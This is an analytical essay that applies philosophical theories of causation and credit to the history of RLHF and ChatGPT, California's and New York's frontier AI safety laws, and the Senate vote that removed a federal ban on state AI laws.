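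In symbols, let A be the method, X everything that had to accompany it, and Y all the other sets that would have been enough. The outcome occurs exactly when (AX or Y) is true, and neither A nor X is enough alone. When someone says that A caused the outcome, Mackie takes them to mean, in the usual case, that A and X were present and Y was absent. (Backup causes, which complicate the last condition, matter more in the case of California's AI laws.)

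The date in the outcome affects what belongs in Y. If no other group could have succeeded by the end of 2022, Y is empty and each of the three causes was necessary. The University of Idaho's *INUS Analysis of Causation* (2004), a course handout, stresses that the "unnecessary" part of the definition then fails. Mackie covered this case by saying that a cause is "at least" an INUS condition. If the deadline were 2030, Y would almost certainly contain something.

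"Necessary" also has a weaker meaning here than usual. Mackie pointed out that a different factor K might replace A, so that KX would also be enough. The method can therefore be an INUS condition even if supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate good example answers, would have worked in its place. Its but-for effect depends on whether anyone would have used that substitute, which the definition doesn't specify.

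Some things that aren't causes also pass the test. In an example the encyclopedia retells, factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock and workers in London then go home. Under the test, the Manchester hooters count as a cause because they belong to a set of conditions that guarantees the workers' departure. Mackie's remedy was, roughly, to ask whether preventing the first event would have prevented the second. A historian of RLHF needs the same check, because the InstructGPT paper and ChatGPT both grew out of OpenAI's work on human feedback. The paper's publication could therefore look like a cause of ChatGPT even if the product would have been the same without it.

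### Three effects of 100%

If the outcome needed all three causes, and we score it as 100% if it occurs and 0% if it doesn't, then each cause has a but-for effect of 100%, as in the version of Nadia's story where the causes work only together. The three effects add up to 300%, although the causes' joint effect is 100%.

The 300% total depends partly on how finely someone divides the causes. If Christiano, Irving and Lowe were each indispensable, listing them separately instead of as "people" raises the total to 500%, even though the history is the same.

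In 2018 John Halstead argued that such totals involve no paradox. In his example, Victoria learns about effective charities from Giving What We Can and gives $1 million to charities recommended by Animal Charity Evaluators. If Victoria or either organisation had been missing, the charities wouldn't have received the money. Each of the three therefore has a but-for effect of $1 million, and their joint effect is also $1 million.

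Halstead explains that these figures come from different comparisons. Victoria's effect is the difference between the actual world and one in which she does nothing and the two organisations do whatever they would have done without her. The joint effect is the difference between the actual world and one in which none of the three acts. The sum of the separate effects doesn't correspond to any possible world, because Giving What We Can would have to exist in that world for Victoria's figure and not exist for its own. The separate figures are therefore correct, but adding them is a mistake.

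The phrase "whatever they would have done" has to cover how others would have responded. Halstead imagines a charity that puts $1 million into bed nets, when a government department would have put in $500,000 if the charity had given nothing. The charity's impact is then the extra $500,000 spent on nets, plus whatever good the department does with the money it saved. Similarly, "OpenAI without Christiano" shouldn't mean the same company with his work left undone, because Amodei might have given the project to somebody else.

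Halstead also thought dividing the credit would lead to bad decisions. Suppose a project will produce $1 billion of benefits only if you add the last $2, and your share of the credit is a billionth. You would count $1 of benefit against $2 of cost and keep your money. One commenter replied with a case where but-for effects seem to mislead instead. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can fund one project together that does 15 units of good, or two separate projects that do 10 units each. Each has a larger but-for effect in the joint project, 15 instead of 10, but the separate projects do more good in total. Halstead answered that persuading Bob to split up would itself have a but-for effect of 5 units. That answer works only if Alice remembers to count what Bob could have done with his money, which is easy to forget when evaluating one's own work.

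The same issue came up in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano complained that if credit were assigned a critic's way, the causes of AI investment would add up to far more than the total, since they would include RLHF, the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the success of transformers. Another commenter replied that such a sum isn't always wrong. If neither of two co-founders would have started a company without the other, their but-for effects add up to twice the company's impact. Likewise, some of the same investment might have depended on both OpenAI's first demonstration of RLHF and who was leading Google.

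Christiano later conceded part of the point, saying that variances have to add up to 100% but effects don't. Suppose investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion. A hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100², even though the movements total $1,000 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but as in the genetics dispute, shares of variance don't measure shares of credit.

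### What would have happened without it

Christiano wrote his post to defend the work he did between 2017 and 2020. Before 2017, he recalls, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, and so had little interest in the harder problems that would follow. A working version would let researchers observe how the method fails instead of arguing about it. It would also provide components for more ambitious proposals such as *debate*, in which AI systems argue before a human judge.

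He also thought that someone would certainly have developed RLHF eventually. In his view, it mattered little to companies' profits at the time because imitation worked nearly as well. He made a "wild guess" that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

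Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, found this hard to believe. He wrote that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He denied that the method was inevitable, since the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have set it up was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

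The figures differ partly because some describe a world without Christiano's work and others describe a world without ChatGPT. Each entry in the last column is a guess about the arrival of powerful AI.

| Removed from history | Who made the estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | a few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
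| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |

Comparing the top and bottom rows would exaggerate the disagreement. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which suggests 4 to 8 weeks or more for a world without the method. But somebody else might have introduced RLHF if Christiano hadn't, so that estimate doesn't describe a world without him.

Estimating RLHF's effect also requires specifying what OpenAI would have used instead. Christiano believed that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example dialogues. He attributed its success to its design as a conversational assistant, its ease of use and the public's ignorance of how far language models had already come. These factors don't reduce RLHF's but-for effect, because ChatGPT may have needed both RLHF and an easy interface, just as a case of cancer may need both smoking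 and asbestos. The effect would be smaller if supervised training could have achieved the same success.

The evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI had sold access to text-davinci-002, which was trained by a supervised method, and to its successor, text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest. OpenAI may also have changed other things, including the data. Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in early 2023, nicknamed Sydney, which gave erratic answers and apparently hadn't been through RLHF. This evidence is also weak, because the claim about Sydney's training was an outsider's guess, and because Sydney could search the web, which gave hostile users another way to provoke it.

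*What just happened?* sides with Habryka and cites the finding that raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to one more than 100 times larger. It describes the larger model as having undergone supervised training, but that model was the original GPT-3, so this comparison can't settle the matter. The InstructGPT paper also includes a more relevant comparison, in which raters preferred InstructGPT to Ouyang and colleagues' own supervised baseline about 73% of the time. This makes it hard to maintain that imitation was just as good, but it doesn't measure how many users or investors a slightly worse chatbot would have lost.

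Even for the same contrast, the two men disagreed about the size of the effect, though less than it first seemed. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes his $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano had assumed a narrower definition of investment and said he would probably accept this estimate. Habryka still expected a larger effect on timing because he thought the new money would go more directly towards the most powerful systems. Neither had measured any of this, so a roughly fourfold difference between their guesses is a small disagreement.

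They also disagreed about whether the effect was good, a question that cannot be settled by estimating its size. Christiano thought that holding back useful methods would lead people to underestimate AI, and that progress would be more abrupt when they found out. He compared avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters turn against them. Habryka feared that ChatGPT had drawn in large companies that would be less careful than the existing laboratories and would make regulation harder.

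Accounts from 2026 are just as divided. In a post on X that May, Jan Leike recalled a field of perhaps a dozen people who worked on making AI safe as a side project, and wrote that using RLHF on language models had made such work "a lot more practical". Leike helped write the 2017 paper and lead the InstructGPT team, so he knows the history first-hand and has a stake in how it is judged. *What just happened?* calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. It objects that Christiano's argument about abrupt progress can excuse speeding up almost anything if one assumes that something else will hold progress back later. These accounts are compatible, because the same method could make safety research easier and also bring dangerous systems closer.

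RLHF may also have sped up AI by giving OpenAI a reason to build stronger language models. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* reports that Amodei wanted a language model strong enough for people to give it feedback and discuss human values with it. In *The Infinity Machine*, Irving recalls struggling to make language models obey instructions and deciding to make the models stronger. If OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly to use human feedback, then removing that idea would also have changed what OpenAI built. Christiano's rough estimate covers early language model training as well as RLHF, and in the comments he said safety researchers' involvement in that training was a better argument for harm than RLHF itself. The founding of OpenAI raises the same difficulty on a larger scale.

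### When the effect is time gained

One critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more profitable. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that this is the main effect any work has in most of science and engineering. Any such harm would still have to be weighed against the work's benefits.

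He was describing *hastening*, in which a cause brings forward something that would have happened later without it. If the outcome occurs at time t₁ with the cause and t₂ without it, the time gained is t₂ − t₁. The value of that time is

benefit per month × (t₂ − t₁) + the value of any lasting changes.

Suppose a training method prevents 5,000 harmful answers a month, and somebody introduces it six months before anyone else would have. The earlier introduction prevents 30,000 harmful answers, or 10,000 if no model is good enough to use the method for the first four months. Lasting effects could matter more. During the six months, the method might let a second research project start early, or it might attract a careless competitor that stays in the market permanently.

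The arithmetic that gave 300% also changes if the three causes only hastened the outcome. If a replacement for the idea would have taken 6 months to appear, one for the people 12 months and one for the institution 18 months, the but-for effects add up to 36 months. If the replacements could all develop at the same time, removing all three causes would delay the outcome by only 18 months, so the separate effects would again exceed the joint effect. But if each replacement had to wait for the previous one, the joint delay would be 36 months, and the effects would be additive. Credit for the time gained would then have a well-defined division, with a sixth going to the idea, a third to the people and half to the institution, even though all three were necessary for the outcome to happen when it did.

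RLHF was probably closer to the first case, because other companies were already building large language models and hiring people who could have worked on them. The lengths of the delays are harder to judge. TeamDay's *John Schulman* summarises an interview Schulman gave after he had left OpenAI and helped start Thinking Machines. In it, he said that a few people with full hindsight could have built something like GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019. TeamDay infers that the obstacle was a lack of knowledge and conviction. But full hindsight would include everything the field learned in the following years, so the three or four years those few people might have saved reflect the joint effect of many ideas. That figure is a poor guide to how long RLHF alone would have been delayed.

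People should also use the same contrast when they count benefits and when they count harms. Habryka remembered defenders of RLHF research saying, before ChatGPT, that the research might well not happen without them. If so, they can't dismiss its commercial effects by saying that somebody else would have done it. *What just happened?* makes the broader complaint that people inside AI companies chose whichever imagined alternative suited them.

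Christiano's partial answer was that the time gained can differ between uses. His team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, and he expected companies to develop it once it did. The method could therefore have reached safety researchers years early but products hardly any earlier. That would be the strongest argument for the work, but it depends on what the researchers did with those years. Christiano admitted that most of the follow-up research, including debate, hadn't worked well on models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected interesting results from models about a hundred times smaller than the research turned out to need, and he considered this the most convincing argument against the value of starting early.

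## California's frontier AI laws: the cause that acted and the backups

On September 29, 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate *frontier models*, the largest and most capable AI systems. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same author. The veto removed one cause of a state AI law, and we can observe what replaced it. This is a little closer to an experiment than we can get with RLHF, because we can't rerun 2022 without it.

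### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

SB 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, was mainly meant to give companies building the most expensive models a legal duty to prevent catastrophes. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, hire outside auditors and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

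In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, did not consider where people used them, and was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024), published the same day, named three experts who would help produce such an analysis. They published their final report in June 2025 and later summed up its approach as "trust but verify".

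Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the first version as largely a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI laboratories. After the report came out, he and the committee rewrote it around transparency. The final law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and fines them up to $1 million per violation if they break it. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

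New York's legislature had by then passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which also required safety frameworks but set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with California's, but legislators won back some stricter terms, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) lists the resulting terms, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

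| | Idea | People | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers must prevent catastrophes | Wiener | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action |
| Expert report | Trust but verify | Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar, Jennifer Chayes | The governor's office |
| SB 53 | Developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Wiener, Newsom | Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project |
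| RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster reports of incidents | Andrew Gounardes, Alex Bores, Hochul | New York's legislature |

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. Hochul signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act that March, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, gives January 1, 2027 as the act's effective date. So in December 2026, California's law has been in force for eleven months and New York's is about to take effect.

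### A backup that never starts

The assassin whose partner holds back is a case of *early preemption*, the kind of causal preemption in which the backup never starts. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the three experts would have had no gap to fill, Wiener would not have needed SB 53, and everyone would have credited SB 1047 with giving California a frontier AI law.

Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, writes such cases as equations, in which 1 means that something happens and 0 means that it doesn't. Let A stand for SB 1047 becoming law in 2024, B for SB 53 becoming law in 2025, and D for California having a frontier AI law at the end of 2025. The imagined history is then

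A = 1
B = not A
D = A or B

To work out what would have happened if SB 1047 had not been enacted, we replace the first equation with A = 0 and leave the other two alone. Then B = 1, so D is still 1. The plain but-for test fails here because it gives enacting SB 1047 zero effect, even though SB 1047 is the only such law California has in the imagined history.

A historian would usually have to guess the second equation, but here the row with A = 0 describes what actually happened, and SB 53 followed.

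David Lewis repaired the test in 1973 by requiring a chain of dependence instead of direct dependence. Collins, Hall and Paul write in *Counterfactuals and Causation* that, on his account, c causes e if both occur, they are distinct, and a chain of events runs from c to e in which each event after c would not have occurred without the one before it. The chain can have no events between c and e, in which case e depends directly on c.

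In the imagined history, the middle event can be that SB 1047 was in force in November 2025. It would not have been in force without Newsom's signature. If a court had struck it down that month, legislators would have had no time to pass another law, and California would have ended the year without one. The middle event depended on the signature, and the outcome depended on the middle event, so the signature caused the outcome.

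The second link depends on Lewis's practice of holding the past fixed. Otherwise, someone could reason backwards that if SB 1047 was not in force in November, Newsom must have vetoed it, and so SB 53 would have existed after all.

### A backup already on its way

In *late preemption*, the backup is already under way when the outcome occurs. In the usual example, two children throw rocks at a bottle. The first rock breaks it, and the second flies through the space where the bottle stood.

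California's and New York's bills were in a similar race. The outcome considered here is that some American state enacts the country's first frontier AI law by the end of 2025. California did so in September, while New York's RAISE Act was waiting for Governor Hochul's decision. This section assumes for now that she would have signed it in December whatever California did.

SB 53 again has no but-for effect, and this time Lewis's chain doesn't help. If any step on SB 53's path had failed, such as the Assembly's vote or Newsom's signature, New York's bill would have become the first such law instead. The outcome therefore depends on none of those steps, so the chain can't link SB 53 to it. In the SB 1047 case, the backup had disappeared long before the outcome, whereas here New York could have come first right up until California did.

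One solution is to include the exact date in the outcome. "The first law arrives on September 29" does depend on SB 53, which on this assumption brought the first law forward by 81 days. But a lobbyist who delayed the bill by a week would then also be a cause of the law, which is as odd as saying that December rain caused a forest fire by delaying it until February.

### The Halpern–Pearl test

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a test that handles the late case. They have published several versions, and the simplest is one that Halpern introduced in 2015. In words, C's having the value c caused E to have the value e if three conditions hold:

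1. C = c and E = e both actually happened.
2. We can hold some set of other variables at the values they actually had, so that changing C would then have changed E. (The set can be empty, which gives the ordinary but-for test.)
3. No smaller part of C would satisfy the second condition. This matters only when C combines several events.

The second condition does the work. In symbols, for some set of variables W with actual values w, and some value c′ other than c,

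(M, u) ⊨ [C ← c′, W ← w] (E ≠ e).

M is the list of equations, u is the set of background facts, and the arrows mean we replace a variable's equation with a fixed value. The symbol ⊨ means that what follows it is true in the model.

A model of the race between the states needs four variables. S is California enacting SB 53, R is New York's legislature passing the RAISE Act, N is New York's bill becoming the country's first frontier AI law, and F is some state enacting a first law by the end of 2025. The equations are

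S = 1
R = 1
N = R and not S
F = S or N

| What we change | What we hold fixed | N | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | 0 | 1 |
| S to 0 | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| S to 0 | N at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R to 0 | nothing | 0 | 1 |
| R to 0 | S at 1 and N at 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows that SB 53 passes the test. New York did not come first, and if we hold that fixed, removing SB 53 removes the outcome. The RAISE Act fails the test because removing it leaves F at 1, whichever actual values we hold fixed.

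This matches what most people would say, but it depends on including N in the model. If the model omits N and uses F = S or R, then removing SB 53 changes nothing even with R held at its actual value, so SB 53 fails the test too. Hitchcock calls the choice of an appropriate model "more a matter of art than science". Here there is good reason to include N, since everyone agrees on which governor signed first. It is less clear what to include when two research groups worked towards the same idea and talked to each other while doing so.

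The test also gives only a yes or a no, so it can't determine a share of credit. The value table can't justify a larger share for California either. The outcome is 0 with neither bill and 1 with either or both, so each bill has a but-for effect of 0, their joint effect is 1 and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Swapping the two bills leaves the table unchanged, so any rule that divides credit from the table alone, ignoring the causes' names, must treat them alike. SB 53 differs in that it became law first, but the table omits the order of events. A historian would reasonably say that SB 53 produced the first law, while a funder who wanted a first law by the end of the year could have saved the money if New York really was certain to act.

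The Halpern–Pearl test also excludes a cause that Lewis's chain includes. SB 53 would not have existed as it did without Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and after the veto, California would have had no frontier AI law in 2025 without SB 53. Lewis's definition therefore counts the veto as a cause of California having such a law. The Halpern–Pearl test does not, because without the veto California would have had one anyway through SB 1047, whether or not we hold SB 53 in place. The veto is still an ordinary but-for cause of SB 53 itself.

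### Strevens's defence of Mackie

Backups are also a problem for Mackie's account, which treats a cause as an INUS condition (a needed part of a sufficient set of conditions). The account usually requires that no other sufficient set was present, which is hard to maintain when there is a backup.

Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, recounts Mackie's example of two criminals, Smith and Jones, whose boss would have sent others to commit the crime if they had not. Mackie concluded that their act did not cause the crime to occur in the full sense. He allowed only that it was a "producing cause", meaning roughly that it affected exactly how the crime happened. Strevens replies that this concedes little, because a bystander's tiny gravitational pull is a producing cause too.

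He thinks Mackie conceded too much. In his example, a prince throws a cannonball at a jar and breaks it, while the sultan's mother stands ready to throw hers if he fails. Several conditions together guarantee that the jar breaks: the prince threw in a certain way, nothing interfered with the ball, the jar was in its path, and the laws of physics hold. If we remove the throw from this list, the remaining conditions no longer guarantee that the jar breaks, so the throw is a necessary part of a sufficient set.

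Strevens requires a cause to be indispensable to only *one* true set of sufficient conditions, and that set can leave out the backup. It therefore doesn't matter that the throw becomes redundant if we add the mother's readiness to the list. Deleting the throw from the list also leaves open whether the prince threw, whereas in the but-for test we suppose that he didn't, in which case the mother throws.

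The same reasoning works for SB 53. The list of conditions is that both houses had passed it, Newsom signed it, no state had enacted such a law before, and a bill that is passed and signed becomes law. His signature is an essential part of that list, which doesn't mention New York. A similar list for the RAISE Act would have to include the condition that no other state acted before December. Strevens allows only true conditions, and this one was false because California had already acted.

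He also considers a harder case, in which the backup helps the actual cause. The prince's throw is going wide and the mother's is on target, but the balls collide in the air and his bounces into the jar. Strevens denies that the prince's throw is redundant, even though any list that includes it must now include the mother's as well. Her throw guarantees a broken jar only if nothing knocks her ball off course, and the prince's ball did. Rival bills could interact this way too. If New York's progress had encouraged California's legislators, the RAISE Act would have been both a backup for SB 53 and one of its causes.

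Strevens's defence works for cannonballs, but he limits it to processes that follow deterministic laws. No realistic list of conditions guarantees that Governor Newsom would sign a bill, so in politics the idea of a sufficient set is an approximation.

### Backups that share a cause

The equation B = not A means that SB 53 appears whenever SB 1047 fails to become law. That fits a veto, but it might not hold if nobody had written SB 1047. Newsom would then have had nothing to veto, and he might never have appointed the experts.

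There is good evidence that the veto prompted the report. A single announcement covered both, and *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, traces the group's task to that announcement. In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener said that Newsom had set up the group in his veto message. The message doesn't mention the group, but the mistake suggests that Wiener closely connected the two. But the announcement also described the work as building on a partnership that followed a 2023 executive order. Some report might therefore have appeared without the veto, though perhaps later and with no bill ready to draw on it.

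It is harder to judge how much the report shaped SB 53. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) calls the law responsive to the report's recommendations. But legislators also drew on SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act, and they departed from the report on some points. They removed a requirement for outside audits, although the report favoured independent evaluation, and they included a threshold based on company size, which the report had warned against. The report may have mattered most by making Newsom willing to sign, since he had asked for evidence and his own experts had provided some. If so, part of its effect came from who had commissioned it, and a historian would have to decide how much credit to give the idea and how much to give the governor's office.

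The people involved were even less independent. Wiener wrote both bills, and two of the groups behind the first also sponsored the second. On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action promised further work on such legislation in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). A year later, in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), Economic Security California Action described the new law as the end of a "multi-year campaign".

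This can give a person more credit than any of the bills that person wrote. If a cause did produce the outcome, its but-for effect on the chance of that outcome is

1 − (the chance that a backup succeeds once the cause is gone).

Suppose, using invented percentages, that without SB 53 New York had a 70% chance of enacting a frontier AI law by the end of 2025. SB 53 then raised the chance of a first law by that date from 70% to 100%, an effect of 30 percentage points. Without Wiener from 2023 onwards, neither of his bills would have existed, the expert report probably wouldn't have either, and Hochul would have had no Californian text to borrow. If that lowered New York's chance to 20%, Wiener's effect would be 80 points. His effect is larger than SB 53's because removing him also weakens the backups.

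The 70% reflects uncertainty about what Hochul would have done without California's text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". California's text gave her a ready-made compromise. Without it, she might have vetoed the bill or had her staff draft another weak version. If she would certainly have vetoed it, and no other state was ready, SB 53 was an ordinary but-for cause of the first law and there was no preemption. Pluribus News' *Newsom signs California AI safety bill* mentions similar bills in Illinois, Massachusetts and Michigan, but legislators there had only introduced them, so they were weak backups for a law in 2025, though they might have been better ones for a law in 2027.

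Based on this record, I think New York would probably have passed a law without SB 53, but with terms drawn less from California's. So SB 53 deserves more credit for the content of New York's law than for its existence.

### Other outcomes, other backups

The outcome considered so far is the existence of a state law. Supporters of SB 53 presumably cared more about what companies do, and that outcome has different backups.

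Most of the leading AI companies would probably have had a published safety framework at the end of 2025 even if California had passed nothing and New York's governor had vetoed the RAISE Act. In a letter that the committee's analysis reprints, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Sixteen companies had pledged to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also commits its signatories to writing one, although they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to deal with the risks. None of this depended on New York's governor.

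SB 53 can't have caused documents that already existed, but it may have caused companies to keep them. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could give laboratories growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic supported the bill and had an interest in binding its rivals, but the argument is plausible, and it implies that SB 53's but-for effect on publication could start near zero and grow. Company promises also carry no fines, so they are no backup for the outcome "a state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework".

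Some of SB 1047's requirements had no successful backup, so the veto determined whether they became law. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amending SB 53 to require annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the amendments before the final vote. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

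| Outcome at the end of 2025 | If Newsom had signed SB 1047 | What actually happened | But-for effect of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| California has a frontier AI law | yes | yes | none |
| California's law requires outside audits | yes | no | complete |
| SB 53 is law | almost certainly not | yes | complete |

Anyone who says that the veto "made no difference", or that it "killed AI regulation in California", has chosen a row of this table.

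### Would governments have founded safety institutes anyway?

People disagree in the same way about government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other countries followed. Some supporters of the AI safety movement credit it with increasing the number of institutes and improving their staffing. Sceptics suspect that governments would have founded them anyway once AI became powerful and famous.

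One sceptic cited Australia, where an advocacy group, Good Ancestors, had pressed for an AI safety institute and probably contributed something to the government's plans for one. But the government's statements mostly stressed deepfake pornography and jobs, and hardly mentioned human extinction, so the decision might have come anyway. A defender of the movement conceded that some of its successes would have happened without it, but said that others would not have, and that getting successes earlier is still worth something. Another participant fairly objected that a list of institutes doesn't show what would have happened without the movement.

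The sceptic's evidence is weak too, because governments often adopt a proposal for one reason and defend it with another. The most obvious backup for Good Ancestors was the example of the British and American institutes. If safety advocates helped to found those, Australia's institute could have been inevitable by 2025 and still have depended on the movement. Removing Good Ancestors alone would then change little, but removing the whole movement from 2014 onwards might change a great deal.

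Worries about deepfakes and jobs could easily have produced a public body for AI, but they are less likely to have produced one that tests whether models can help make biological weapons, or one staffed by people who had studied such risks for years. National security may be another motive for such a body. In 2025 the Trump administration took "safety" out of the American institute's name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but kept it testing models for national security risks. This suggests that a government with little sympathy for the safety movement saw a use for the institute once it existed, though it is much less certain that the same government would have built one from nothing.

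## The 99–1 Senate vote and the 2026 midterms: more causes than needed

A bill before Congress in the summer of 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, which might have left California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with little effect. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many people and groups had worked to defeat it, and 51 votes would have been enough, so its removal was overdetermined.

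### How the ban failed

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, led the push for the ban. He and his allies put it in a large budget bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions with no real bearing on the budget out of such bills, so Cruz tied the ban to federal grants for AI and broadband. Axios reported that this backfired. Campaigners warned that states that regulated AI would risk their share of a $42 billion broadband programme and $500 million of new money for AI.

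Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the loudest Republican opponent. On Sunday, June 29, she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that shortened the ban to five years and made some allowance for laws protecting children online. Opponents quickly said the deal had a loophole that would leave Tennessee without its protections for children and artists. Blackburn dropped the deal within about a day and went back to trying to remove the whole ban, now with Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey. Support for Cruz collapsed, and even he voted to remove the ban. The only vote to keep it came from Thom Tillis, who was reportedly voting against every amendment on principle.

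Plenty of people could claim credit. Grace Chong, of Steve Bannon's *War Room* show, said the show had played a key part in changing Blackburn's mind. Others credited Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who campaigns against big technology companies. Axios listed governors, state legislators, attorneys general from both parties, conservative pundits, religious organisations, labour unions and more than 100 consumer and children's advocacy groups.

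Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and fears that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, was glad the ban failed but thought the opposition that finally defeated it had essentially nothing to do with the dangers that worried him most. Opponents talked about privacy, children, copyright, bias against conservatives and the power of technology companies. He still presumed that fear of catastrophe had mattered a great deal in the background. If he was right, judging by senators' public arguments gives that fear too little credit, though nobody has measured by how much.

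### Preventing a preventer

The vote prevented a ban that would have prevented states from enforcing laws such as SB 53. Philosophers call this pattern *double prevention*. In Ned Hall's example, Suzy flies off to bomb a target and Billy escorts her. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing wouldn't have happened without Billy, but he did nothing to the target. Hall concluded in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) that "cause" covers two relations: *dependence*, which links Billy to the bombing, and *production*, which links only Suzy to it.

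On Hall's view, the senators played the same role in SB 53 as Billy did in the bombing, while Scott Wiener and Governor Newsom produced the law. Jonathan Schaffer, another philosopher, offers a good reason not to give the senators less credit on that account. He points out that many guns fire by double prevention. Pulling the trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring, and nobody thinks this makes the shooter any less of a killer.

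Double prevention is hard to assess in practice because it requires two guesses. The vote made a difference to SB 53 only if the ban would otherwise have become law and would then have stopped SB 53. The House still had to accept the Senate's text, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative, had said she would vote against the bill if it contained the ban. The House passed the final bill by only four votes, so a few such refusals might have defeated the ban anyway. And because the Senate's version made the ban a condition of grants, California might have kept its laws and given up the money. If the ban had a 60% chance of becoming law and, once law, a 50% chance of stopping SB 53, the vote raised SB 53's chance of survival by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30 percentage points.

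### One vote out of 99

Now consider the vote alone, and assume that the amendment needed 51 votes, because a 50–50 tie defeats an amendment unless the vice-president breaks it. If any one senator had switched from yes to no, the amendment would still have passed 98 to 2, so each yes vote had a but-for effect of zero. At least 49 of the 99 would have had to switch to defeat it, because 48 switches would have left 51 yes votes.

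Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern wanted a measure that distinguishes a landslide from a close result. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), they define a cause's *degree of responsibility* as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. In the Senate, 48 others must switch before the count stands at 51 to 49 and one more switch would decide it. So k is 48, and each yes vote has a degree of 1/49, or about 2%. Their own example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, each voter has a degree of 1/6, and if the result is 6 to 5, each of the six has a degree of 1.

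The Shapley value gives each of the 99 votes a share of 1/99, because the votes were interchangeable.

| Measure for one yes vote | Result of 99–1 | Result of 51–49 |
|---|---|---|
| But-for effect | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/49 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 1/99 | 1/51 |

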